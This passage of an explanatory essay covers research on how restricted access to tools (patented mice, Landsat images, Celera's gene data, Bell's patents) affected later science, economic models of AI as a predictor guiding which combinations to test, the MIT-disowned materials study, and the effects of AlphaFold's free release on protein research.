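Murray and her co-authors tested their theory using two kinds of genetically engineered mice, both covered by patents that the chemical company DuPont owned or licensed. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch genes on in particular cell types, as Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. Harvard's patent on them seemed to cover any mouse made with such a gene, according to lecture slides from the Collège de France.

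DuPont used these patents to demand expensive licences, yearly progress reports and a claim on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, that ended most of these demands for academics. They could now order the mice from the non-profit Jackson Laboratory by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee. The agreements did not cover knock-out mice, in which scientists have switched off a gene, so researchers studying the agreements' effects could use these mice as a comparison.

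Researchers who use a strain of mouse normally cite the article that introduced it. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary of the published study, reports that the economists linked 2,171 mice to such articles. They then compared how citations changed for the newly available mice, about a tenth of the sample, with how they changed for the others over the same years. Williams, citing a 2008 draft, reports that easier access raised citations by 20 to 40%.

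Most of the additional citations came from researchers and institutions that had not cited the mouse before. The new articles also appeared in a wider range of journals, and many more of their keywords were new to research on that mouse. The number of new keywords usually falls as a strain gets older, because the laboratories that have it keep working on similar questions. For Cre-lox and Onco mice, it rose again after 1999.

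Citations measure activity better than discovery, but the arrival of newcomers fits the idea that the price of access had deterred speculative experiments. An experiment with a 5% chance of producing a result worth $100,000 is worth $5,000 on average. A laboratory would try it if access cost $1,000 but not if it cost $10,000. A laboratory with a proven line of research could justify either price.

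Satellite images are a larger case, and the newcomers' work is easier to trace. NASA launched the Landsat programme in 1972 to photograph the Earth from space. From 1985 a private operator charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate that a typical study needed six images to compare three places at two dates. The cost of these images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or $7,500 each for two teams that shared them.

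Growing interest in the environment could have raised the number of papers anyway. Nagaraj and his co-authors therefore divided the Earth into blocks about 115 miles across and compared those that had many good images by 1985 with the rest. Clouds and technical faults had caused the differences in coverage, and easier access should matter most where there were many images to buy.

Publications on the well-photographed blocks roughly tripled relative to the other blocks, and highly cited ones rose sixfold. Both increases start from small numbers, since the average block had 0.15 papers a year and a highly cited one about once in 500 years. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. The result held when the researchers left out China, where science was expanding quickly, and when they compared Landsat papers with 50,000 other papers in Earth and environmental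 science. Because the price cut and the end of the sharing ban happened at the same time, we can't tell which mattered more.

Growth was strongest among authors at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries. Papers by newcomers to Landsat covered 3,982 places that no Landsat study had covered before, compared with 1,965 for papers with an earlier user among their authors. This is partly because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place. Newcomers used 2.49 new words per abstract, compared with 1.73 for established users. Some of these words concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that spreads disease in parts of China and that Western scientists might well have ignored.

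Nagaraj and colleagues treat these findings about diversity as descriptive because they lack the comparison between blocks that supports the main result. But they checked whether established users could easily have done the same work. Outside the United States, newcomers were on average 3,196 km from the places they were first to study, while established users would have been 5,799 km away. People seem to choose questions close to home, and giving a few well-funded groups more data would not easily reproduce that pattern.

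### Contracts and patents on genes

Prices for the mice and the images were high enough to exclude people. The company Celera let academics use its gene data for free in non-commercial research, but research still suffered. Celera, led by the scientist Craig Venter, formed in 1998 to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA, in competition with the public Human Genome Project. The public project posted its sequences online within 24 hours. Celera published a draft in 2001 and stopped, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced all of the same genes.

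In between, Celera controlled 1,682 genes by contract. Anyone could look at the data but not pass them on, and a company that wanted to sell a product based on them had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for data they knew would soon be free because, Venter said, they "didn't want to wait for it."

Williams compared these genes with 2,851 others that entered the public domain in 2001. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two groups as a share of the average for all genes, after adjusting for the number of papers published about each gene before 2001.

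| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap after allowing for earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 21% |
| Use in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 23% |

The correction is necessary because the public project targeted genes of known medical importance first, so Celera's genes were less promising from the start. It reduces the gap in papers from 40% of the average to 15%. Williams estimates the overall loss at 20 to 30%.

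Her most convincing comparison is among Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of papers each year. But years later, the genes that stayed under contract for an extra year were still less likely to have a known link to a trait or disease, although the difference is statistically clear only in some years. These results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research.

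The effect of a one-year delay was still visible six years after the last of Celera's genes entered the public domain. The figures probably overstate the fall in total research, since some scientists must have worked on other genes instead.

By contrast, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had on average no important effect on follow-on research. Patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so Sampat and Williams used two methods to separate the effect of the patent from the value of the gene. They linked the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Genes in unsuccessful applications are a better comparison than ordinary genes because someone had thought them worth patenting too.

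This finding is strong evidence against the idea that every exclusive right slows science. It doesn't contradict the Celera result, because a scientist can read a patent application's description of an invention without signing anything, whereas Celera's contract terms applied to everyone who obtained its data. Williams also cites surveys in which biomedical researchers changed their choice of project when they couldn't get materials, data or software. Since the finding is an average, patents may still have blocked research on a few genes.

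Patents can also hold back later innovation. In 1956 the Bell System, which dominated the American telephone industry, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. They measured this by how often later patents cited Bell's over the next five years, compared with citations to closely matched patents that belonged to other companies. The measure misses inventions that were never patented.

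The published version, Watzinger and colleagues (2020), reports a lasting increase only outside telecommunications, even though the government had brought the case to open up the market for telephone equipment. This is probably because Bell remained the main buyer of such equipment. Rivals could use its patents freely but had few customers, while companies in other industries didn't depend on Bell to buy their products.

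### Why some restrictions did more damage

Celera's data were free for academic research, so price alone doesn't explain the pattern. The terms themselves were a deterrent. One scientist told Williams that she wasn't sure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academic biologists also hoped to commercialise their work, so the free terms might not have applied to them.

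A company that wanted a licence for a diagnostic test had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing gene-based products itself and could have copied it. Bell's position in the telephone industry and DuPont's claim on later discoveries would have worried possible users for similar reasons, since in each case the owner could profit from a user's success after the user had done the work.

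None of these studies measures the effect of complete secrecy. Scientists had published descriptions of the mice, Bell's patents described its inventions, and Celera displayed its sequences on a website, so outsiders knew what existed and could ask for access. Complete secrecy should be worse, since nobody can ask for a licence to something they have never heard of.

The range of people who could use a tool mattered in several cases. Newcomers accounted for most of the new work on mice and for many of the new subjects in satellite research, and small companies made the most use of Bell's patents. Watzinger and colleagues note that economists see start-ups as a source of more radical inventions. The extra research would have contributed less to recombination if it had come from the same experienced users doing more of the same work.

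### What private reward paid for

Some of these tools might have arrived later, or never, without the prospect of profit. The public genome project planned to finish in 2005. After Celera entered the field, the project sped up its work and moved the date to 2003, which many observers attributed to the competition.

The benefit of Celera's entry could easily have exceeded the harm. Celera's genes were about 6% of those now known, so a 30% loss of research on them is a 1.8% loss overall, assuming that they were as important as the rest. Even if that loss lasted for all nine years from 2001 to 2009, it would add up to about two months of research on the whole genome. If Celera's entry brought the complete sequence forward by more than that, science probably gained overall.

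That doesn't justify the restrictions themselves. Williams suggests that a government or foundation could have paid Celera a lump sum to put its gene data in the public domain, much like a patent buyout. Celera would still have had a reason to sequence the genes, and researchers would have had the data two years earlier. But someone would have had to set the price, and a government that pays too little discourages the next company.

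The studies of opened tools can't show how much inventors would invent if they expected to lose control of the results. Bell had to give up royalties on inventions it had already patented. The mouse study comes closest to an answer. In its published version, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that scientists created no fewer Cre-lox and Onco mice after the agreements. But academics, who work for reputation as well as money, developed many of those strains, and a company deciding whether to spend billions might respond differently.

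Williams (2017), in *How Do Patents Affect Research Investments?*, argues that judging a patent system requires knowing three things: how making inventions public affects research, how stronger patents affect investment in new technology, and how existing patents affect later research. The studies of mice, genes, telephone patents and satellite images mostly provide evidence on the third. They provide less on investment in new technology, so a policy of opening tools could look better in these studies than it would over several decades.

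### How a private AI system differs

When the owner of a gene or a mouse withholds it, outsiders lose every combination that includes it. An AI model is mainly a tool for finding combinations, so if a company withholds one, outsiders can still search all 4,950 pairs of public ideas, but with weaker tools. They may reach the same result later, whereas a laboratory without an Onco mouse couldn't run experiments that required one.

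An AI company can also keep its model private but publish the model's discoveries. If it publishes 20, outsiders who had 100 ideas now have 120, and their possible pairs rise from 4,950 to 7,140. The company can publish a proof and still sell its model. Celera couldn't have done this so easily, because its sequences were both its results and the product it sold.

On the other hand, a general model is useful in many more fields than a single gene or mouse, so keeping it private would affect all of those fields. People like those who used Landsat to study local diseases or unfamiliar places couldn't apply the model to questions its owner hadn't thought of. Published results wouldn't fully replace this access, since they cover only the questions the owner asked.

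Selling access to a model would let more people choose which questions it is used to study, but it could bring back the problem that companies had with Celera. A chemist who develops an unpublished idea on a hosted model has to send the idea to the model's owner, which may employ chemists who could pursue it themselves.

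## AI as a guide to which combinations to test, 2017–2026

Roughly 10^60 molecules might serve as drugs, according to Oettl (2026) in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Weitzman and Jones modelled how many combinations exist and how many of them people try, but neither included a tool that predicts which ones will work. Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have added such a tool in a series of papers since 2017. In their models, a good predictor can make most of the tests in a search unnecessary, but whether it raises growth permanently depends on assumptions that are hard to check. A 2024 study of a materials laboratory seemed to confirm much of the theory, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned the study in 2025.

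### A formula with room for a predictor

In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal and colleagues begin with one researcher, who can reach A^φ of the world's A ideas, or 10 out of 100 if φ is 0.5. She can include or leave out each of them, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. (This counts single ideas and the empty set, which make little difference when the numbers are large.)

If Z is the number of combinations, her discoveries in each period are:

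new ideas = β × (Z^θ − 1)/θ

The constant β measures how productive she is in general. The exponent θ (theta), which lies between 0 and 1, sets how quickly extra combinations lose their value. When Z is large, 1% more combinations bring about θ% more discoveries. Adding R researchers, who duplicate some of each other's work, gives the full function:

new ideas = β × R^λ × ((2^(A^φ))^θ − 1)/θ

As θ goes to zero, the formula becomes the standard knowledge production function. For a very small θ, Z^θ is close to 1 + θ × ln Z, so the fraction is close to ln Z, which equals 0.69 × A^φ. This gives 0.69β × R^λ × A^φ, the standard function with c equal to 0.69β. For 1,024 combinations, the fraction is 10 when θ is 0.1, 7.2 when θ is 0.01 and 6.9 in the limit.

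Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this limit with a cook who starts from a recipe that works and changes one ingredient at a time. If she knows 20 ingredients instead of 10, she has 20 variations to try instead of 10, but the number of possible recipes rises from about a thousand to about a million. Changing one ingredient at a time works badly when ingredients interact, because changing two together may succeed where changing either alone fails. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is good at picking up such interactions. It could therefore let researchers search more of the possible combinations, which would raise θ in the formula.

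Even a small θ makes a large difference in the end. In this example, one researcher has a β of 1 and a φ of 0.5.

| Stock of ideas | Ideas within reach | New ideas, θ = 0 | Growth, θ = 0 | New ideas, θ = 0.1 | Growth, θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 6.9% | 10 | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 3.5% | 30 | 7.5% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 27.7 | 1.7% | 150 | 9.4% |
| 6,400 | 80 | 55.5 | 0.9% | 2,550 | 40% |

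With θ at zero, growth slows steadily. With θ fixed at 0.1, it slows at first and then explodes.

### What each kind of AI changes

Literature search tools raise φ, the researcher's access to existing ideas. BenchSci, for example, searches millions of papers to find which antibodies and other compounds have worked in experiments. Prediction tools raise θ, or simply β. Atomwise predicts which molecules could make good drugs, and Deep Genomics predicts how changes to a cell's DNA affect the cell.

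In the model, the literature search has the lasting effect on growth. Long-run growth is λn/(1 − φ), where n is the growth rate of the population and therefore of the number of researchers. If n is 1% and λ is 1, knowledge grows by 2% a year when φ is 0.5 and by 2.5% when φ is 0.6. Neither θ nor β is in this formula, so a better predictor speeds up growth only temporarily.

Agrawal and colleagues get this result by assuming that θ falls back to zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any tool to handle. They acknowledge that the assumption is appealing because it rules out runaway growth. If developers improved predictors fast enough to keep θ from falling, the gain would last, and they end by speculating that this could lead to an "economic singularity".

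The lasting gain from better access is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on a tool raising the exponent φ. To raise φ from 0.5 to 0.65, a tool must double a researcher's reach from 10 ideas to 20 when the world has 100, and almost quadruple it from 100 to 398 when the world has 10,000. A search engine that only ever doubled her reach would have the same long-run effect as a higher β, leaving the long-run growth rate unchanged.

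The third way to reach more combinations is to form teams. Two researchers with 10 different ideas each have 20 between them, and so about a million combinations instead of two sets of 1,024. If θ is zero, they make the same number of discoveries together as apart. If θ is 0.1, they make 30 as a team, compared with 20 working separately. If they share five of their ten ideas, the team has only 15 and makes about 18 discoveries. A predictor is therefore more valuable to people who pool different knowledge. A separate parameter, η (eta), is the chance that an organiser knows any given researcher well enough to recruit them. Agrawal and colleagues credit email and file sharing, more than AI, with making teams easier to form.

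### Testing the likeliest candidates first

The formula treats prediction as an exponent and describes little of what happens in a laboratory. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model the laboratory directly. They assume a fixed set of candidates, such as molecules, because they think this describes how scientists were using AI more accurately than a general search over ideas does.

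A predictor estimates each candidate's probability of success. The laboratory ranks the candidates and tests them in order until one works, or until the next test would cost more than its expected value. If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $20,000, the laboratory stops when the next candidate's chance of success is below 2%.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates work. If a laboratory tests the candidates in random order, the 10 that work split the 990 failures into eleven runs averaging 90 each, so finding the first success takes 91 tests on average. Now suppose a predictor places five of the working candidates in its top 50, and the laboratory tests those 50 first, in random order. The five split the other 45 into six runs averaging 7.5 each, so finding the first success takes 8.5 tests on average. If each test costs $20,000, the average cost of finding the first success falls from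 $1.8 million to $170,000.

At those prices, the random search would not have been worth starting. Its first test costs $20,000 and has a 1% chance of winning $1 million, so its expected value is $10,000. A candidate from the top 50 has a 10% chance, so testing it has an expected value of $100,000. A better predictor can therefore lead laboratories to run more tests in total, because it makes more projects worth starting.

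Better prediction can also reduce the number of candidates a laboratory tests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 candidates, each worth testing and with a 3% chance of working. If it tests them all, the chance that at least one works is 95%. A better predictor then puts the chance at 25% for each of ten candidates and about 0.6% for each of the rest. The laboratory now tests at most ten, and still has a 94% chance of finding one that works.

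These examples assume that the laboratory can wait for each result before starting the next test. If a test takes a year, 8.5 tests in sequence take 8.5 years. Testing ten of the top 50 at once gives a 69% chance of a success within one year, but the laboratory pays for all ten tests even if the first would have worked. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that quick tests and good predictors work best together. They discuss "self-driving" laboratories, where robots run the tests and the results immediately improve the predictor. Without enough testing capacity, laboratories may get little benefit from better predictions.

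### When the ranking is wrong

A predictor that ranks candidates no better than chance doesn't slow the search, because the laboratory still needs 91 tests on average. A predictor slows the search when it is systematically wrong, perhaps because its developers trained it on molecules very unlike the ones that work. If its top 50 contains no good candidates, the laboratory wastes 50 tests and then needs another 86 on average to find a success among the remaining 950, or 136 in all.

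If the top 50 contains either five good candidates or none, following the list saves tests on average as long as the chance that it contains five is above about 36%. The laboratory can also give up on a bad list early. If five of the 50 worked, the first 20 tests would all fail only about 7% of the time, so 20 straight failures would be good reason to distrust the predictor. In the model, researchers can update the predictor and rank the remaining candidates again after every failure.

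Mistakenly low predictions are harder to notice than mistakenly high ones. If the predictor gives a good molecule a 1% chance of working, the laboratory in the example never tests it and never discovers the mistake. One remedy is to test some unlikely candidates on purpose, especially where data are scarce, because the results improve later predictions. But other laboratories can benefit from those results too, so a company has too little reason to pay for the tests. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a case for public subsidies.

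Failed experiments are also useful training data, but researchers tend to leave them in their notebooks because journals prefer successes. Unlike Celera's data, these results can stay unavailable even when no contract restricts them. They would be easy to share, but because they often aren't shared, other scientists repeat the same failures.

### A method of invention, and a race to control it

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) had already warned that companies would try to keep such data to themselves. They saw deep learning as an example of what the economist Zvi Griliches called "the invention of a method of inventing" in his 1957 work on hybrid corn. Double-cross hybridisation was a way of breeding many new corn varieties, each suited to a different place, so the method was worth far more than any single variety.

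Some methods of invention are useful in only one area, such as the Onco mouse, which Cockburn and colleagues say changed medical research but has no obvious use in aerospace or energy. Deep learning seemed to them to be both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology, which many industries can use and which keeps improving as they use it. Their data on papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 showed a marked shift towards applied work on learning algorithms after 2009. This evidence, which they called preliminary, shows that researchers were adopting the method but not that it helped them discover more.

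Cockburn and colleagues warned that a company with more test results can train a better predictor and gain a lasting advantage, even if everyone can use the same basic algorithms. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to race for control of important datasets and of the algorithms for particular applications. If ten drug companies each keep 10,000 test results private, for example, each can train its predictor on only 10,000 of the 100,000 results, and a newcomer has none. Cockburn and colleagues suggested that governments encourage the sharing of core datasets, though they also saw plenty of new companies entering the field at the time.

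This would reduce recombination in a way the earlier arithmetic of closed ideas leaves out, because outsiders might know every ingredient and still be unable to tell which combinations are worth testing. By 2023 Agrawal and colleagues were also worried about a few large companies' growing control of the general models on which many scientific tools depend.

### Uneven gains across stages and fields

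*AI in Science* (Agrawal and colleagues, revised March 2026) places ranking and testing within four stages of research, which run from question to test. The stages' productivities multiply together. In the earlier example, the predictor raised the success rate of a test from 1% to 10%, so a laboratory running the same number of tests would have ten times as many successes.

The gain from better prediction is limited because a success rate can't exceed 100%. If 1% of tests succeed at first, prediction can produce at most 100 times as many successes from the same number of tests. After that, a laboratory can get more successes only by running more tests or finding better questions and ideas.

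The chapter also differs from the 2018 model in its predictions about long-run growth. Agrawal and colleagues now make the number of new ideas proportional to the existing stock, as Romer did, so a lasting rise in the productivity of any stage raises growth permanently. They call the assumptions behind this strong and adopt them to keep the model simple. The change from a temporary gain in 2018 to a permanent one in 2026 therefore comes from the choice of formula, not from new evidence.

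They expect the largest gains from AI where a search meets three conditions set out by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: the space is too large to search exhaustively, the goal is clear enough to train a model on, and there are enough real or simulated data. In the 2023 paper, they added a fourth condition, that no good predictive theory already exists. Predicting protein structure, the problem DeepMind built AlphaFold to solve, met these conditions.

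| Field | Where AI helps most | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | Predicting protein structures and screening molecules | Laboratory validation and clinical trials |
| Materials science | Predicting which crystals are stable | Making and measuring real samples |
| Experimental physics | Filtering collisions and finding patterns in large datasets | Telling a new effect from instrument noise |
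| Theoretical physics | Recovering known equations from data | Forming new concepts where data are few |
| Economics | Analysing data and designing surveys | Choosing questions and establishing causes |
| Machine learning | Trying thousands of designs in code | Telling a real advance from overfitting |

Oettl compares drugs with computer chips. AI has made it much faster to choose candidate molecules and lay out circuits, but a drug still needs clinical trials that take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, and a chip still needs a good architecture and reliable manufacturing. In software, the tests also run on a computer, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle of design and testing thousands of times.

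Agrawal and colleagues expected human insight to remain essential for the main ideas in mathematics and theoretical physics. They wrote this before the AI results in mathematics that began in May 2026.

### What they leave to human judgement

Agrawal and colleagues define judgement as the ability to recognise what matters about an actual or possible state of the world, including its practical and ethical significance. A model might predict that one molecule binds strongly and another is less toxic, but somebody has to decide how much toxicity is acceptable. Somebody also needs judgement before there are any candidates to rank, to notice that an observation is surprising and guess at an explanation.

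Algorithms can find patterns that people then turn into hypotheses for researchers to test. Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan knew that a defendant's appearance in a police photograph helped to predict whether an American judge would detain them before trial, but not which features mattered. They had an algorithm alter the photographs so that the defendants looked more likely to be released, and asked people to describe the difference. People said that the altered faces looked better groomed and fuller. The effect of grooming is intuitive, but hardly anyone would have discovered the effect of a fuller face by looking through thousands of photographs.

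Agrawal and colleagues assume in the chapter that human judgement will still be needed for roughly the next ten years. As an example of tasks that are hard for AI, they use the ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. When the second version came out in 2025, AI systems scored only in the low single digits. By the time they finished the chapter, the best systems solved 54.2%, compared with 60% for the average person. This rapid rise casts doubt on the ten-year timeframe, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because solving a puzzle with one right answer is much simpler than choosing a research question.

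### The materials study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of a large American company, which had supposedly given them an AI tool for proposing new materials, team by team in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

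The details closely matched the theory of prioritised search, with human judgement correcting the ranking. The study reported that the tool had taken over more than half of the work of generating ideas, and that scientists were spending more of their time deciding which of its suggestions to test. The best scientists had almost doubled their output because they could recognise promising candidates, while many others had wasted time on false leads. The random order also appeared to allow a fair comparison between similar scientists with and without AI, which economists rarely get. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two prominent economists at MIT, praised the work publicly, and newspapers reported it widely.

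In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research questioned the paper's description of the laboratory and its tool. Acemoglu and Autor couldn't resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which reviewed the paper confidentially. In May MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself, and asked that the paper be withdrawn from public circulation. It added that the author was no longer at the university. It didn't publish its detailed findings, citing student privacy.

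Readers therefore can't rely on any of the paper's numbers, including those that seem plausible. Neither the numbers' close match with the theory nor the paper's withdrawal is evidence about whether the theory is true.

### The evidence that remains

The best remaining evidence concerns the design stage. Agrawal and colleagues cite GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that assessed more than two million possible crystals and predicted that 380,000 are stable. A stable crystal may not be one that anyone can make or use. In medicine, researchers at McMaster University and MIT used AI to screen a large set of compounds and found abaucin, a possible antibiotic against a dangerous hospital bacterium. They went beyond prediction and tested the molecule in the laboratory, but it is still only a candidate treatment.

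Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum-chemistry simulations to train a model to search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics argued that the materials it selected would not bind the gas as predicted, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". A co-author replied that the team had aimed to try out better methods, not to identify new materials conclusively. On either view, a long list of candidates is weak evidence about the rate of discovery until somebody has tested them.

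Broader studies mostly count papers, which are a weak guide to discovery. Kusumegi and colleagues (cited by Agrawal and colleagues) found that researchers who adopted language models posted 36% to 60% more manuscripts, depending on the preprint server. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't. Energetic or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, which would make its effect look larger than it is.

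Some evidence suggests that better predictions make testing more valuable. Cavalli found that after AlphaFold arrived, specialist laboratories hired more biologists to check and interpret its predictions. Kim found that such tools speed up work where data are plentiful but don't by themselves lead researchers into areas where data are scarce.

Agrawal and colleagues also predict that improvements in AI will help most where more scientists know how to use it. Oettl offers preliminary evidence by comparing subfields of the social sciences and humanities before and after Google released the language model BERT in 2018. The share of researchers with AI expertise rose more in subfields that already had more AI experts. This result leaves open whether those subfields also made more discoveries.

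None of this work compares similar laboratories with and without a predictor to see how many useful materials or drugs they found. The withdrawn study had appeared to make that comparison.

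## What followed the free release of AlphaFold, 2021–2026

The release of AlphaFold 2 allows a better comparison of research with and without a predictor. In July 2021 Google DeepMind made predicted protein structures available free online. For most proteins this was new information, but for some it added little, because biologists had already worked out the structure by experiment. Economists have compared the two groups and found that biologists turned towards the newly described proteins. Drug research hasn't clearly followed, and studies disagree about whether experimenters began working in new areas.

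### What DeepMind gave away

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). Many attempts fail. The Protein Structure Initiative, which tried to produce structures in large numbers from 2000 to 2017, obtained one for fewer than 3% of the proteins it selected (Mohnen and Gans 2026, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*). Since the 1970s, biologists have solved about 130,000 distinct structures, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

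AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape by comparing related proteins from many organisms and finding statistical patterns that show which amino acids are probably close together. Every two years, researchers test such programs in a contest called CASP, where entrants predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016, the winning teams rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level assessors treat as equal to an experiment.

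In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. A year later the free database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein then known. Measuring that many structures at $100,000 each would cost $20 trillion. Each prediction comes with a confidence score from 0 to 100, which helps users decide how much to trust it.

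DeepMind therefore gave away both a tool and its results. Biologists could look up a structure in the database on an ordinary laptop or, with more computing power, run the code on a protein the database didn't include.

### More attention to neglected proteins

Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that Bouncer, a protein on zebrafish eggs, is essential for fertilisation, but didn't know how it recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction. The team combined this prediction with what it already knew about eggs and guessed that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Experiments supported the idea. Without the prediction, such scientists would "have had to just wait and hope" for somebody else's breakthrough, Hill says in Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight*.

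To find out how common this is, Hill and Stein followed 546,646 well-documented proteins from 2017 to 2024. About 8% already had an experimental structure when AlphaFold's predictions came out. They counted papers about each protein, excluding those that report structures, and compared how fast the counts grew for proteins with and without an earlier structure. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Because many papers concern several proteins, Hill and Stein counted them in three ways. They also counted tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug.

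| Outcome | Change for proteins without an earlier structure, relative to the others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, counted once for each protein they concern | +16% | +14% to +19% |
| Papers, divided equally among their proteins | +22% | +19% to +26% |
| Papers about a single protein | +25% | +21% to +30% |
| Binding tests | +2% | −22% to +34% |

By 2024 the relative increase in papers had reached 35% to 40%, spread across several topics. Papers on what proteins do rose by 16%, while those on gene expression, sequences, disease and interactions between proteins rose by 60% to 100% by the end of the period. Research on phenotypes, the visible traits that a protein affects, showed no clear change.

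The effect on the whole field was smaller. Before the release, the 8% of proteins with known structures accounted for more than half of all papers, if each paper on several proteins is divided among them. A relative increase of 22% would raise the other proteins' share from about 44% to about 49%.

These figures show that the direction of research changed, but we can learn little from them about its pace. In Hill and Stein's data, the yearly number of papers fell after 2021, by about 39% for proteins with known structures and 29% for the rest. This is probably because expert curators take years to add papers to the database. We therefore can't tell whether AlphaFold increased the total amount of protein research or only moved some of it from one protein to another.

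It is also uncertain how much of the shift AlphaFold caused. By 2024, papers about proteins without an earlier structure cited AlphaFold about 50% more often than papers about other proteins, which suggests it played a part. Yet only about 2% of the papers cited it, far too few to account for a 16% increase. Either most scientists who used a prediction didn't cite AlphaFold, which Hill and Stein think possible, or something else contributed. The estimates also fall to between 7% and 17% if a protein counts as solved whenever biologists knew the structure of a fairly distant relative.

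### Drug research

Hill and Stein found no increase in binding tests on the newly described proteins, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one in basic research. Only about 1% of the proteins had any published test, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

If the lack of an increase is real, one explanation is that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins most useful for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, citing an estimate that drugs could target as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. They think it more likely that researchers need to know what a protein does in a disease before they look for molecules that bind to it, and they can't learn this from a structure alone. The increase in papers on disease could eventually supply that knowledge. Predicted structures may also be good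 enough for biologists but not for chemists. Henderson notes in *AlphaFold in drug discovery* that whether chemists can rely on a prediction depends heavily on the protein and the question.

### Predictions as a starting point for experiments

After AlphaFold's release, experimenters kept adding structures to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at the same rate or slightly faster, even though a computer could now predict structures. By early 2024, more than 60% of new entries used data that the teams had collected after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects.

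Habit may be part of the reason, since structural biologists have spent years learning to do these experiments. But the predictions also have gaps. Terwilliger, Liebschner, Croll and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data and found that many matched very closely, while some were wrong despite very high confidence scores. Hill and Stein cite that study's estimate that about 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold places "very confidently" are meaningfully out of position. Many proteins also change shape as they work, and Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) report that AlphaFold often misses the alternative shapes.

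Structural biologists seem to share these doubts. In a survey by Hill and Stein, only 6% said they trusted predictions enough to skip experimental validation always or most of the time, and 71% said they usually or always did not. *What Was AlphaFold?*, an essay by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project that is hostile to the AI industry, quotes the survey.

AlphaFold did change how researchers ran the experiments. About three-quarters of the structures come from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and infer its structure from the pattern of scattered waves. The pattern lacks some of the information they need, so they usually start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it to fit the data. This is faster and easier than the other ways of recovering the missing information, but it requires a similar structure.

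Before AlphaFold, just under half of the teams working on a protein with no measurable similarity to any solved protein used this method, compared with more than 90% of teams whose protein was closely related to a solved one. After the release, the method's use in the first group rose by 21 percentage points. Many of these teams used a predicted structure because no related protein had been solved. By early 2024, among teams that named their starting structure, AlphaFold was the source for more than half of the proteins without a similar experimental structure and for 10% of the others.

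Fitting a predicted structure to X-ray data combines methods in a new way. So far it has mostly made an existing job easier, and it hasn't visibly raised the total number of structures people solve.

### Did experimenters move into new territory?

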